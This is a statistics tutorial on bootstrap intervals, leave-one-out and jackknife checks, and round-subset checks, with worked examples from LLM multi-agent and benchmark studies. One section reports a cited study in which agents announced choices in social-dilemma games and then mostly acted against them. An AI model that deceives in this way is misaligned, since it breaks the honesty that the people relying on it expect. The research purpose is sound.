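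Pairing by question works the same way, but it changes what the interval means. Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, added statements to agents' prompts about how the agents relate to one another. In one experiment, three agents debated 1,000 exam questions. When the statements told agents to follow each other's recommendations, initial disagreements ended in consensus 43.1 percentage points more often than when the statements told them to go against each other (95% interval 37.8 to 48.2). Because Shen and colleagues redrew questions, the interval describes how the result would vary with a different set of questions, not how it would vary if the same agents debated the same questions again.

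### Why the interval is too short with few runs

Take a single condition with n runs, average x̄ and standard deviation s, computed in the usual way with n − 1 in the denominator. A run redrawn at random from these n has variance

(1/n) × Σ(x − x̄)² = ((n − 1)/n) × s²

because the observed runs are now the whole population, and the variance of a whole population has n in the denominator. The average of n redrawn runs has a variance n times smaller. The half-width of the percentile interval is therefore about

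1.96 × √((n − 1)/n) × s/√n

The true mean μ lies inside the interval when |x̄ − μ| is no larger than this. Dividing by s/√n turns the condition into

|x̄ − μ| / (s/√n) ≤ 1.96 × √((n − 1)/n)

If the results follow a normal distribution, the ratio on the left, apart from its sign, follows Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than the normal because s is an uncertain estimate and is sometimes much too small. A t interval allows for this with a larger multiplier, but the percentile interval does not, and the factor √((n − 1)/n) shortens it further.

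| Runs | Multiplier in the percentile interval | Multiplier in the t interval | Coverage of the percentile interval, one mean | Coverage, difference between two conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.60 | 4.30 | 75% | 82% |
| 5 | 1.75 | 2.78 | 85% | 88% |
| 10 | 1.86 | 2.26 | 90% | 92% |
| 30 | 1.93 | 2.05 | 94% | 94% |

The last column assumes that both conditions have n runs and the same spread. With five runs in each, the interval excludes zero in about 12% of experiments where the condition has no effect, instead of the intended 5%. With three in each, it does so in about 18%.

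The figure for three runs can be derived without assuming normal data. There are 27 equally likely ways to redraw three runs, and one of them picks the lowest run three times. Its probability is 3.7%, which is more than 2.5%, so the lower limit of the interval, the 2.5th percentile, is the lowest run. For the same reason, the upper limit is the highest run. The interval therefore misses the true mean whenever all three runs are above it or all three are below it. For a symmetric distribution, this happens with probability 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%.

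Drawing more resamples does not make up for having few runs. Five runs allow 5⁵ = 3,125 ordered draws, but many of these contain the same runs in a different order, so only 126 resamples are distinct. In general, n runs give C(2n − 1, n) distinct resamples, the number of ways to choose n items from 2n − 1. Drawing 10,000 or a million resamples only determines more precisely how often each of the 126 occurs. Hesterberg recommends 10,000 draws where accuracy matters, to reduce simulation noise, but warns that bootstrapping does not overcome the weakness of a small sample.

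Having many runs in total doesn't help either if researchers redraw within small groups. Hesterberg recalls a British government survey of welfare fraud that sampled two people from each of many strata. With n = 2 the factor is √(1/2), so the bootstrap standard error was 29% too small, however many strata there were. An agent study with three seeds in each of twenty scenarios has 60 runs, but if researchers redraw within scenarios, the bootstrap standard error is still 18% too small.

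### Thirty-six cells from three seeds

The number of independent units can be smaller than it looks. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) had 25 agents discuss a contested topic for ten rounds, then compared the diversity of their final opinions with that of the same agents writing alone. They combined three models, four topics and three random seeds into 36 cells, and ran each cell on three communication networks. The variance of opinions was on average 0.212 lower after group discussion than when the agents wrote alone. Resampling the 36 cells gave a 95% interval from 0.166 to 0.260.

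Each seed fixes the agents' starting opinions, their dispositions and the two randomly generated networks, and all twelve combinations of model and topic reuse the same seeds. A seed that produces a population that converges easily can therefore affect all twelve results at once. Fadel and colleagues acknowledge this and call their intervals "probably somewhat too narrow".

Their published results for the 108 group runs allow a rough check. Diversity falls by an average of 0.24 for one seed, 0.18 for another and 0.22 for the third. A t interval with the three seeds as units runs from about 0.14 to 0.28, which is roughly one and a half times as wide as the published interval but still well above zero. Most of the extra width comes from the t multiplier of 4.30, since the three averages are no further apart than we would expect if the cells were independent. The finding that groups lose diversity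 is therefore fairly safe for these models and topics.

Resampling the right unit but keeping the percentile bootstrap would have made the problem worse. With three units, the interval runs from the lowest unit average to the highest, here 0.18 to 0.24, which is narrower than the interval from resampling the 36 cells.

### Five runs of a fishing game

Shen and colleagues also used a game called GovSim, in which three agents fish from a shared stock for up to twelve months. The remaining stock doubles each month, up to a limit, and the game ends early if the stock collapses. A score of up to 100 rewards long survival and restraint. For each of four models and three kinds of relation, the researchers compared five runs in which all the stated relations were positive with five in which all were negative.

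With only five runs per condition, random draws are unnecessary. The researchers listed all 3,125 ordered resamples of each condition and computed the difference for each of the nearly ten million pairs. Their intervals therefore contain no simulation noise, and any remaining weakness comes from the small number of runs.

The twelve intervals differ enormously in width:

| Model and relation | Difference in score | 95% interval | Width |
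|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, influence (narrowest) | +82.2 | +81.6 to +82.8 | 1.2 |
| Qwen-3-32B, attitude (widest) | +24.7 | −13.7 to +63.4 | 77.1 |

In the first comparison, the five runs of each condition must have had almost identical scores. In the second, the scores varied greatly, probably because some groups preserved the stock and others destroyed it, which changes several parts of the score at once.

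The narrow interval is easy to overread because resampling can only repeat outcomes that occurred in the five runs. If GPT-4.1's friendly groups destroyed the stock in one game out of ten, there would still be a 59% chance of seeing no collapse in five games. A single collapse would remove most of that run's score and lower the five-run average by something like 16 points, far outside the interval. There is strong evidence that the effect is large for this model, but five runs are too few to estimate it to within a point.

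The short multiplier matters most for intervals that end near zero. Ten of the twelve intervals lie entirely above zero. For two conditions with five normally distributed runs each, a t interval is 2.31/1.75, or 1.32, times as wide as a percentile interval. Widening the ten by that factor moves the lower limits of three, all for LLaMA-3.3-70B, slightly below zero (for attitude, from +7.7 to about −1.5). Scores in this game are far from normal, so the factor is only a guide. The three LLaMA results are still suggestive, particularly because they all point the same way, but they are weaker evidence than their percentile intervals imply.

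### When the interval and the exact test disagree

Zheng and colleagues report a bootstrap interval and an exact permutation test for each comparison of runs, and the two sometimes conflict:

| Greenfield comparison | Runs | Effect | Bootstrap interval | Exact p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction, GPT-4.1-mini | 8 and 5 | +0.112 | +0.01 to +0.22 | 0.11 |
| Interaction, Llama-4-Scout | 8 and 5 | +0.533 | +0.01 to +0.99 | 0.11 |
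| Briefs alone, main model | 5 and 3 | −0.425 | −0.825 to −0.050 | 0.125 |

All three intervals exclude zero, but none of the tests is significant. The lower limit on the p-value does not explain this. The test comparing five runs with three has 56 possible assignments, so its p-value could have been as low as 1/56, or about 0.018.

The percentile interval is short enough to explain the conflict on its own. If the conditions have equal spreads, a t interval is about 1.2 times as wide as the percentile interval for eight runs against five, and about 1.5 times as wide for five against three. All three intervals include zero when widened by these factors.

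The permutation test is still not correct in every case, because the two procedures rest on different assumptions. Both require independent runs. The permutation test also requires that, if there is no effect, the labels are interchangeable, which means that the condition changes neither the average nor the spread. When these assumptions hold, its false-positive rate is correct for any number of runs. If a condition makes the runs more variable without changing their average, that rate is no longer guaranteed for a claim about averages. The risk of false positives rises when the smaller group is the more variable one. In Greenfield, the five runs without interaction vary more than the eight with it, but the gap between the two groups is too large for this to matter.

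The bootstrap allows the two conditions to have different spreads and gives a range for the effect. But it is justified only if the observed runs represent all possible runs well, and three or five runs rarely do.

With so few runs, the test is therefore the better guide to whether chance alone could explain a difference, and a percentile interval that barely excludes zero adds little. Readers who want to know how large the effect might be need an interval with better coverage, because a p-value of 0.11 doesn't measure the size of an effect.

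Researchers disagree about whether to put the exact test or the intervals first. Zheng and colleagues base their conclusions on the exact test. Mouseli and Moayedi noticed the same conflict in their own data and made the intervals their main summary. They had hundreds of episodes but often only a few rule violations. Their test randomly flips the sign of each episode's difference to show how large a total could arise by chance.

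The bootstrap and the sign-flip test can disagree when only a few episodes differ between conditions. Suppose that 300 paired episodes come out the same in both conditions except for four, all of which favor the same condition. A bootstrap resample gives a difference of zero only if it misses all four episodes, which has probability (296/300)³⁰⁰, or 1.8%. This is below 2.5%, so the 95% interval excludes zero. Under sign flipping, the four differences all agree in 2 of 16 patterns, so p = 0.125. At least six such episodes are necessary for p to fall below 0.05. With so few differing episodes, the sign-flip test is more cautious, and the episodes that come out the same don't affect its p-value.

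### No bad outcomes in ten runs

The bootstrap fails completely when every run has the same outcome. Suppose an agent does nothing harmful in ten runs. Every resample then contains ten harmless runs, so the bootstrap interval for the rate of harm is 0% to 0%. Taken literally, this would mean that ten runs had proved the agent never does harm.

An exact interval comes from asking which true rates are compatible with the result. If the agent does harm with probability p, the chance of seeing none in ten runs is (1 − p)¹⁰. The 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end, so its upper limit solves

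(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.025, which gives p = 1 − 0.025^(1/10) = 0.31

Ten clean runs are therefore compatible with a true rate as high as 31%. The limit falls to 17% with 20 clean runs and to 3.6% with 100. A limit of 1% requires about 370 clean runs.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, studied this problem for tests with few questions. The CLT is the central limit theorem, the basis for the familiar interval of the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. That interval also shrinks to nothing when all outcomes agree, and this happens in practice. On a set of 15 competition problems from 2025, both the familiar interval and the bootstrap gave some models error bars of zero width. For zero events in ten runs, the methods they compare give:

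| Method | 95% interval for the rate |
|---|---|
| Bootstrap percentile | 0% to 0% |
| Estimate ± 1.96 standard errors | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 0% to 28% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 0% to 31% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.2% to 28% |

The Wilson interval contains every candidate rate that is less than 1.96 standard errors from the observed rate, where the standard error is calculated from the candidate rate instead of the observed one. To compute a Bayesian interval, one starts with a prior, a distribution that expresses what one believes about the rate before seeing data, and updates it with the outcomes. A uniform prior treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally plausible.

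To measure coverage, Bowyer and colleagues simulated data with known true rates. They drew 100 rates evenly between 0 and 1 and, for each rate, generated 200 data sets of each size (3, 10, 30 and 100 outcomes). At the small sizes, the bootstrap and the familiar interval both covered the true rate much less often than they should. Even at 100 outcomes, the familiar 95% interval covered it only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to the intended coverage at every size. The exact interval never fell below the intended coverage, but it was wider than necessary.

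With three outcomes, the bootstrap's coverage in this setting can be calculated by hand. If all true rates are equally likely, so are 0, 1, 2 and 3 successes. Zero or three successes give an interval of zero width, which misses the true rate. One or two give an interval from 0% to 100%, which always contains the true rate but is uninformative. The coverage is therefore exactly 50%. The same calculation for ten outcomes gives about 78%, well below the 90% for normal data, mainly because all the outcomes agree at two of the 11 possible counts, 0 and 10.

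### Better intervals for small experiments

For a measured outcome such as drift, the simplest replacement is a t interval in Welch's version, which allows the two conditions to have different spreads. For Greenfield, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.223²/8 + 0.326²/5) = 0.166

and Welch's formula gives about 6.4 degrees of freedom, so the multiplier is 2.41. The interval runs from +0.52 to +1.32, compared with +0.62 to +1.21 from the bootstrap. It is 37% wider, and the conclusion doesn't change.

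A t interval relies on roughly normal results and can be poor when a few runs are extreme. Hesterberg finds that the usual advice of 30 observations is far too low for strongly skewed data and suggests a figure more like 5,000. No method can reliably infer the shape of a distribution from five runs, so when outcomes are skewed, showing every run is better than relying on any interval. T intervals also work poorly for yes-or-no outcomes. When Bowyer and colleagues used them to compare two success rates with very few outcomes, coverage improved, but the intervals were more than 100 percentage points wide.

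Several variants of the bootstrap try to repair the percentile interval:

- The **expanded percentile interval** reads off more extreme percentiles, chosen so that the width matches a t interval. With five runs, Hesterberg's formula gives roughly the 0.1st and 99.9th percentiles in place of the 2.5th and 97.5th. The interval for a mean still can't extend beyond the lowest and highest observed runs, so with three runs its coverage stays at 75%.
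- The **bootstrap-t interval** computes a t statistic in every resample, meaning the redrawn effect minus the observed effect, divided by that resample's own standard error. The percentiles of these statistics then replace the multipliers from the t table. This handles skewness well in larger samples. In tiny ones, some resamples consist of a single run repeated, with a standard error of zero. For one condition with three runs, this happens in one resample out of nine.
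- The **BCa interval** (bias-corrected and accelerated) shifts the two percentiles to allow for bias and skewness. When the data are symmetric there is almost nothing to shift, so it is about as short as the ordinary percentile interval.

None of these is a good choice for three runs. With several dozen runs, the ordinary percentile interval is usually adequate for a difference between averages, unless the data are badly skewed.

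For yes-or-no outcomes, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval for a single rate and a Bayesian interval for a difference between two rates. Suppose, for example, that harm occurs in 0 of 10 runs without messages and in 3 of 10 with them. With uniform priors, the updated distributions for the two rates are Beta(1, 11) and Beta(4, 8), and the probability that the second rate is higher is 95.5%. Fisher's exact test, a permutation test for such counts, gives p = 0.21 on the same data.

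The gap between these two answers comes partly from the prior. Bowyer and colleagues cite a 1969 result that Fisher's test corresponds to a Bayesian analysis with extremely cautious priors, which assume the most unfavorable rate in each condition. The uniform prior is also an assumption, and an odd one for rare harms, because it puts the rate at 50% on average before the first run. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, Bayesian intervals mostly did no worse than the usual ones, even when the prior was wrong. But with ten runs the prior still visibly affects the answer, so a researcher who uses one should report how the answer changes under another.

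## Deleting one run at a time: leave-one-out

A bootstrap interval shows how much an effect varies but not which runs are responsible. In a **leave-one-out check**, the researcher deletes each run in turn, putting it back before deleting the next, and recomputes the effect from the remaining runs, so 13 runs give 13 recomputed effects. Usually, the effect passes if it keeps its sign every time. A stricter version also requires its interval to exclude zero every time.

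The leave-one-out check shows how much an average depends on each unit. Leave-one-out cross-validation, despite its similar name, measures how well a model fitted to all units but one predicts the missing unit. For example, Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, used two runs of a discussion to fit equations describing how opinions change, then used those equations to predict a third run.

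### How far one deletion moves an average

If n runs have mean x̄, their total is n x̄. Deleting a run with value x leaves a mean of (n x̄ − x)/(n − 1), so the mean moves by

(n x̄ − x)/(n − 1) − x̄ = (x̄ − x)/(n − 1)

Deleting one run from a set of three shifts the mean by half of that run's distance from the original mean. With 30 runs, the shift is one twenty-ninth of that distance.

Suppose the n values are paired differences with a positive mean x̄. Deleting one value makes the mean negative only if that value exceeds n x̄, the sum of all the values, because the rest then add up to less than zero. If five differences average +1, deleting one reverses the sign only if it is above 5.

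In Greenfield, the conditions are separate, so each deletion changes only one of the two averages:

| Condition | Deleted run | Effect from the other 12 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 1.3750 | +0.961 |
| Interaction | 1.5000 | +0.943 |
| Interaction | 1.5625 | +0.934 |
| Interaction | 1.6250 (either of two) | +0.925 |
| Interaction | 1.8125 | +0.898 |
| Interaction | 1.8750 | +0.889 |
| Interaction | 2.0625 | +0.863 |
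| No interaction | 0.3750 | +0.820 |
| No interaction | 0.6250 (either of two) | +0.883 |
| No interaction | 1.0000 | +0.977 |
| No interaction | 1.1875 | +1.023 |

The effect stays between 0.82 and 1.02. The largest changes come from deleting runs in the condition without interaction, which has fewer runs and a wider spread. In the second scenario, Riverton, the run averages that Zheng and colleagues publish give a range of 0.81 to 1.01.

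Deleting one run can't change the sign of the difference in Greenfield, because the results of the two sets of runs don't overlap. The exact p-value rises from 0.0008 to between 0.001 and 0.002, but only because 12 runs allow fewer reassignments than 13.

### The jackknife

The recomputed averages also give a standard error. For the mean of one condition, the **jackknife standard error** is

√[ ((n − 1)/n) × Σ (mean without run i − x̄)² ]

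An ordinary variance divides the sum of squares by about n. The jackknife multiplies it by nearly 1 instead, because the deleted means share most of their runs and so lie very close together. Substituting the shift (x̄ − x)/(n − 1) turns the expression into

√[ Σ(x − x̄)² / (n(n − 1)) ] = s/√n

which is the usual standard error of a mean. For a difference between two conditions, the squared standard errors add. Greenfield gives √(0.0062 + 0.0213) = 0.166, the same figure that Welch's t interval uses.

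The jackknife is older than the bootstrap, and Efron's paper introducing the bootstrap is subtitled "Another look at the jackknife". For a mean, the jackknife standard error doesn't include the factor √((n − 1)/n) that shortens percentile intervals, so it is 12% larger than the bootstrap's with five runs and 22% larger with three. The jackknife needs only n recomputations, which helps when each one is slow.

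The jackknife can fail badly for statistics that change in jumps. The median of the eight interaction runs in Greenfield is 1.6250, and deleting any one run doesn't change it, because the two middle runs have the same value. The jackknife standard error is therefore zero. The bootstrap avoids this problem here because some resamples have a different median.

### What passing is worth

The jackknife formula also shows how easy the sign check is to pass. Suppose that deleting one run would bring a positive effect E down to exactly zero, a shift of −E. The shifts within a condition add up to zero, so the other n − 1 shifts add up to +E, and their squares add up to at least E²/(n − 1). The squared standard error is then at least

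((n − 1)/n) × (E² + E²/(n − 1)) = E²

Deleting one run can therefore reverse the sign of an effect only if the effect is no larger than its standard error. A t test requires about two standard errors or more for significance, so a significant difference between averages always keeps its sign when one run is deleted, and reporting that it did adds no information.

Some effects that are not significant also pass the leave-one-out check. The difference of 0.230 in Greenfield between talking and writing alone (p = 0.14) is 1.6 standard errors, so deleting any one run cannot change its sign. Over the 13 deletions, it stays between +0.15 and +0.32.

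An effect can also pass when the condition does nothing at all. Take n paired differences from a normal distribution with a true mean of zero. Each deleted mean is equally likely to be positive or negative. If the deleted means were independent, all five would agree in sign only 6% of the time with n = 5. But any two of them share n − 2 of their n − 1 values, so their correlation is

(n − 2)/(n − 1)

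and they tend to fall on the same side of zero. With n = 3 the correlation is 1/2. The probability that three normal variables with a common correlation r are all positive is 1/8 + 3 arcsin(r)/(4π). Since arcsin(1/2) = π/6, this comes to 1/4. All three are negative equally often, so the sign survives every deletion exactly half the time.

For larger n, one can split each deleted mean into a part w that all of them share and an independent part of its own. Integrating over w gives

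pass rate = 2 ∫ φ(w) × Φ(w√(n − 2))ⁿ dw

where φ is the normal density and Φ the cumulative probability.

| Paired differences | Correlation between deleted means | Pass rate with no effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.75 | 53% |
| 10 | 0.89 | 59% |
| 30 | 0.97 | 70% |

The pass rate rises with n because deleting one run changes the result less. Two separate conditions with five runs each give a similar pass rate, a little under 60%.

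Passing is thus weak evidence against chance. Even if real effects always passed, a pass with five pairs would multiply the odds in favor of a real effect by only 1/0.53, or 1.9. A significant result from a test with 80% power multiplies them by 0.80/0.05, or 16. A pass does show that no single extreme run is responsible for the sign.

### Deleting a whole workload or software system

Units often come in groups, such as all the runs on one task, and a researcher can delete one group at a time. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RELIC*, studied teams of programming agents that turn recurring problems into shared rules, which the surrounding software enforces. They compared these teams with similar teams that could not make rules, on ten workloads with three seeds each. They then left out each workload in turn, using the results of two of their three models. A contract in the table is a group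 of related acceptance tests and is complete only when all of them pass.

| Outcome | Gain from rules, in percentage points (95% interval) | Range over the ten deletions | Gain above zero | Interval above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete contracts | +6.5 (2.8 to 10.5) | +5.4 to +8.0 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Test cases for visible requirements | +7.7 (2.2 to 13.0) | +6.6 to +9.3 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
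| Known issues resolved | +7.9 (2.9 to 14.4) | +6.7 to +9.5 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Deleting one workload would have reversed the gain in complete contracts only if that workload had gained more than 65 points, ten times the average. In the second row, the gain never falls below 6.6 points, whichever workload is deleted. The two intervals in that row that include zero show that the estimate was not very precise even with every workload included, not that two workloads produced the gain.

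Because the workloads have equal weight, the deletion formula can also recover the result for a deleted workload from the change in the average. Deleting the workload Mini Blobstore raises the average gain in complete contracts from 6.51 to 7.98 points, which implies that teams with rules did about 6.7 points worse than teams without them on that workload. Du and colleagues' detailed case study comes from Mini Blobstore, but in that example the team with rules completed two of five contracts and the team without them completed none. The average over all runs is the better guide to how rules affect results on Mini Blobstore.

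Du and colleagues report no leave-one-out results for their fourth main outcome, test cases for requirements that the agents never saw. This outcome is the most likely to depend on a few workloads. For Claude Opus 4.6, the gain was 19.4 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 49.3.

In *DISTDEBUG-BENCH*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) left out one whole software system at a time. Their benchmark contains 120 real bugs from 11 distributed systems, and an agent has to point to the faulty blocks of code. GPT-5.4 found 66.6% of them on average, and leaving out any one system changed this by at most 2.1 percentage points.

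When a deletion removes m of N bugs at once, the average moves by

m × (overall average − group average)/(N − m)

so the size of the group matters as well as its distance from the average. GPT-5.4 did worst on the database HBase, with 40.0%, but HBase has only five bugs, and leaving it out raises the average by 1.2 points. Ray, a system for distributed computing, has 21 bugs and a score of 56.7%, and leaving it out raises the average by 2.1.

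The 66.6% is a single score, not a difference between conditions, so it has no sign to reverse. Jiang and colleagues' main finding, that agents find the right file more often than the right block, is a difference and so could reverse. For GPT-5.4 this gap is 14.5 points, and it stays between 13.1 and 15.3 whichever single system is left out.

### When one case decides the average

One average in Pokharel and Dantu's discussion study fails the leave-one-out check. In the study, three copies of a model, arranged in a ring, diagnose a patient from a list of symptoms. Over five rounds, each agent sees one neighbor's previous answer and revises its own. The DeGroot rule, an older equation for such discussions, moves each agent's opinion part of the way toward its neighbor's. Pokharel and Dantu added a pull toward the agent's own hidden belief, which they call an anchor.

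For each of ten diseases, they fitted both equations to two of the three seeds and predicted the third, leaving out each seed in turn. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect prediction, 0 for doing only as well as always predicting the average change, and negative for doing worse.

| Model | Average score, DeGroot | Average score, anchor | Diseases where anchor beat DeGroot |
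|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.10 | 0.08 | 7 of 10 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.13 | −0.94 | 2 of 10 |

For Qwen, the anchor equation scores 0.023 lower on average. It scores 0.33 lower on AIDS, and deleting that one disease puts it ahead by 0.011. Deleting allergy instead also puts it ahead. The average therefore doesn't show which equation suits Qwen better, and Pokharel and Dantu describe the margin as within noise.

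For gpt-oss, the anchor equation's average of −0.94 comes almost entirely from one disease, COVID, on which it scored −9.43. Without COVID, its average rises to 0.00, compared with 0.14 for the DeGroot rule. DeGroot still predicts better, but its lead shrinks from 1.07 to 0.14.

The COVID score of −9.43 also hides a second weak case, the anchor equation's score of −0.79 on AIDS. Statisticians call this masking, and it is a weakness of any check that deletes one unit at a time. Deleting both diseases leaves averages of 0.10 and 0.15. The count of two wins in ten describes the gpt-oss result better than the average does, because no single disease can change the count much.

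### Reading the run before dropping it

When deleting one run changes the sign of an effect, the next step is to read that run's transcript. It may contain a software fault, as when Amar's supply-chain software recorded failed calls as orders of zero. Or the agents may really have done something unusual, such as fishing a stock to collapse. In that case the run belongs in the result, because deleting it would hide a behavior the setup can produce.

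Researchers should delete a run, even a faulty one, only under a rule that applies to every run in every condition, regardless of outcome. Jiang and colleagues had such a rule. For each bug, they took the first three attempts, by run number, that produced a complete answer in the right format. Wrong and empty answers counted.

Exclusions with good reasons can still decide a comparison. Du and colleagues also tested their system on CooperBench, a benchmark in which agents add pairs of interacting features to existing software. They excluded 183 of its 652 pairs because the official tests demanded behavior that the task description didn't mention or left unclear. The table compares their system with a published team of agents that has a leader and runs on a different model:

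| Pairs included | Du and colleagues' system | Team with a leader |
|---|---|---|
| All 616 with an official verdict | 63.0% | 63.5% |
| 535, after excluding definite defects | 71.6% | 70.7% |
| 469, after all exclusions | 79.1% | 74.4% |

The exclusions turn a deficit of half a point into a lead of almost five. Of the 147 pairs excluded between the first row and the last, the leader's team had passed 42 and Du and colleagues' system only 17. Du and colleagues document a reason for every exclusion and apply the same exclusions to both systems. But they audited the tests while their own runs were under way, so failures may have drawn their attention to particular tests. The 79.1% is a fair estimate only if they would have excluded the same pairs without seeing any results. They also publish the unfiltered figures, so readers can see how much the exclusions change the result.

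### Deleting several observations at once

An effect can persist when any one data point is deleted and still depend on a small group of them. Gao, Wang and Yu (2026), in *AgentPulse*, scored 50 AI agent products on benchmark results, adoption, online sentiment and the health of the project behind them. When they deleted each product in turn, every correlation they report stayed within 0.05 of its full-sample value. The correlation between sentiment and adoption was −0.29, so it stayed negative in all 50 deletions. But it had been weakly positive in an earlier version of the data with 36 products, and they attribute the change to the 14 products they added.

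Checking every possible group soon becomes impractical. A sample of 400 observations contains about a billion groups of four, and at one second per analysis, trying them all would take over 33 years. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, developed a fast way to find approximately the small group whose removal changes a result the most:

1. Give every observation a weight of 1. Deleting an observation means setting its weight to 0.
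2. For each observation, compute the derivative of the result with respect to its weight. This derivative is the observation's influence.
3. Sort the observations by influence.
4. Add up the influences from the most favorable observation downwards until the total is large enough to reverse the result. The number of observations added, divided by the sample size, is the share that one would have to delete.
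5. Run the full analysis once more without those observations.

If the result reverses in the fifth step, a group that can reverse it certainly exists, however rough the approximation was. If the result doesn't reverse, some other group of the same size might still reverse it.

The approximation assumes that influences add up. For a mean, the influence of an observation is (x − x̄)/n, so the predicted shift from deleting m observations is Σ(x̄ − x)/n, summed over those observations. The exact shift is Σ(x̄ − x)/(n − m). The approximation is (n − m)/n times the exact shift, so it is only 0.1% too small when ten of 10,000 observations are deleted, but 40% too small when two of five runs are. *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023), which applies the method to gene-expression data, also notes that the approximation is most accurate for small subsets.

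Experiments with a handful of runs don't need an approximation, because a computer can try every deletion in an instant. Greenfield has 78 pairs of runs and 286 groups of three. Of the pairs, deleting the 0.3750 run and a 0.6250 run, both from the condition without interaction, lowers the effect most, to 0.742. Deleting the other 0.6250 run as well lowers it to 0.586.

Broderick and colleagues applied their method to published economics experiments. In a trial of microcredit in Mexico, removing one observation out of 16,500 changed whether lending appeared to raise or lower household profit. In a study of public health insurance in Oregon, removing less than 1% of the data reversed the estimated effect on some health outcomes, even where the original estimates were precise. Other results held up when 5% or even 10% of the data was removed.

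The Oregon result is consistent with the earlier finding that one deletion can't reverse a significant effect, because 1% of a large sample contains many observations and the method removes the most favorable ones. Removing the top 1% of a normal distribution lowers its mean by 0.027 standard deviations, whatever the sample size. If a million observations average 0.02 standard deviations above zero, their mean is 20 standard errors from zero, but removing the most favorable 1% makes it negative. Collecting more data narrows the standard error but doesn't reduce this sensitivity, which depends on how large the effect is compared with the spread of individual observations.

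Language model leaderboards are an obvious application, since they often rank models on small differences. In 2025, researchers including Broderick applied the method to rankings based on people's votes between pairs of answers, and found that removing a tiny share of the votes could change which model came first. In the benchmark of Jiang and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Opus 5.5 by 0.81 points on 120 bugs, a total lead of 0.97 bugs. Deleting a single bug that Astra always located in full and Opus always missed would swap them.

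This kind of sensitivity doesn't by itself make a result wrong. Broderick and colleagues stress that it can arise in a large sample with no gross outliers and a correct statistical model. They advise against discarding sensitive results and suggest treating them as less likely to hold in somewhat different populations. A group chosen because removing it changes the result most is also very unlikely to go missing by chance, and ordinary standard errors already allow for chance.

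Worst-case deletion thus deserves more weight when observations could go missing selectively. There is usually no reason to expect this when all runs of one setup were completed and included. It is a concern when runs crash, time out or reach a token limit, because the lost runs may be the ones in which agents behaved differently. If 3 of 100 runs are missing and the effect remains after deleting the 10 most favorable observed runs, the missing runs are unlikely to matter unless their outcomes were far more extreme than any in the data.

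## Recomputing the result on some of the rounds

The bootstrap and the leave-one-out check treat each run as a block, whereas a **round-subset check** recomputes the effect from only some of the rounds in every run. Each of the usual subsets can reveal something different:

| Rounds kept | What a changed effect may point to |
|---|---|
| All but the first few | Start-up behavior, before agents have seen any results |
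| All but the last few | A change near an end that the agents know about |
| First half and second half, separately | Learning or slow drift |
| Odd rounds and even rounds, separately | Behavior that alternates |
| All but one, for each round in turn | One unusual round |

In the study by Lorè and colleagues, most of the agents running on Qwen switched their action every round when they had no messages, so odd and even rounds could give very different results.

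This check needs an outcome measured during the run. The Greenfield effect can't be recomputed this way because Zheng and colleagues gave the personality questionnaire only before the first round and after the thirtieth. To find out whether the +0.917 effect depends on the last ten rounds, they would have to give some agents the questionnaire after round 20.

Some papers use "round" to mean a repeated batch, and recomputing a result for each batch is a different check. *Remembered as Brief* (2026), which tests whether stored user preferences make assistants leave out important information, has two "generation rounds" of 71 and 29 scenarios. Five models ranked almost the same in both (rank correlation 0.90). In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026), the gain from giving agents planning information was 5.6, 6.8 and 9.1 percentage points in three repetitions of the same tasks. Agreement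 between batches is much stronger evidence against chance than agreement between rounds of the same runs, because each batch contains fresh answers or runs.

### One bad round in ten

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play six games for ten rounds each. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, an agent that volunteers gets $0. The others get $1 each if somebody volunteers, but everyone loses $5 if nobody does. In each round the agents plan privately, announce a choice and then make their real one. Afterwards they rate how much they trust each other, and the ratings go into the next round's prompts. The researchers ran each game 20 times with each of three models, using the same model for all five agents.

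Groups running on Llama 4 Maverick averaged −5.00 in the first round and between −0.09 and +0.28 in every later one. Their average is −0.38 over all ten rounds and +0.13 without the first.

An average of −5.00 means that nobody volunteered in any of the 20 runs. In that round, 98% of the agents acted against their announcements, so nearly all of them had said they would volunteer. Each probably left the job to the others, who had just promised to do it.

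A new group earns an average of −0.38 per round over a ten-round game, but +0.13 per round after that first failure. The −0.38 depends on the length of the game, which the researchers chose. If later rounds stayed at +0.13, the average would be positive only in games longer than 38 rounds.

Leaving the first round out of the average doesn't remove its effect on later rounds. The agents entered the second round with trust ratings based on the first, so the +0.13 doesn't show what a group would earn if it had never failed.

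### Subsets that disagree

Shi and colleagues' published round averages also allow a comparison of the models GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The table adds a second game, Public Goods, in which each agent receives five tokens per round and decides how many to put into a pool. The pool grows by half and all five agents share it equally, so the group earns most if everyone contributes, but each agent earns more by keeping its own tokens.

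| Rounds | Volunteer's Dilemma, GPT minus Claude | Public Goods, Claude minus GPT |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | +0.67 | +0.44 |
| Without the first | +0.20 | +0.50 |
| Without the last | +0.75 | +0.38 |
| First five | +1.03 | 0.00 |
| Last five | +0.31 | +0.88 |
| Odd rounds | +1.21 | +0.41 |
| Even rounds | +0.13 | +0.48 |
| Each round deleted in turn | +0.20 to +0.79 | +0.38 to +0.55 |

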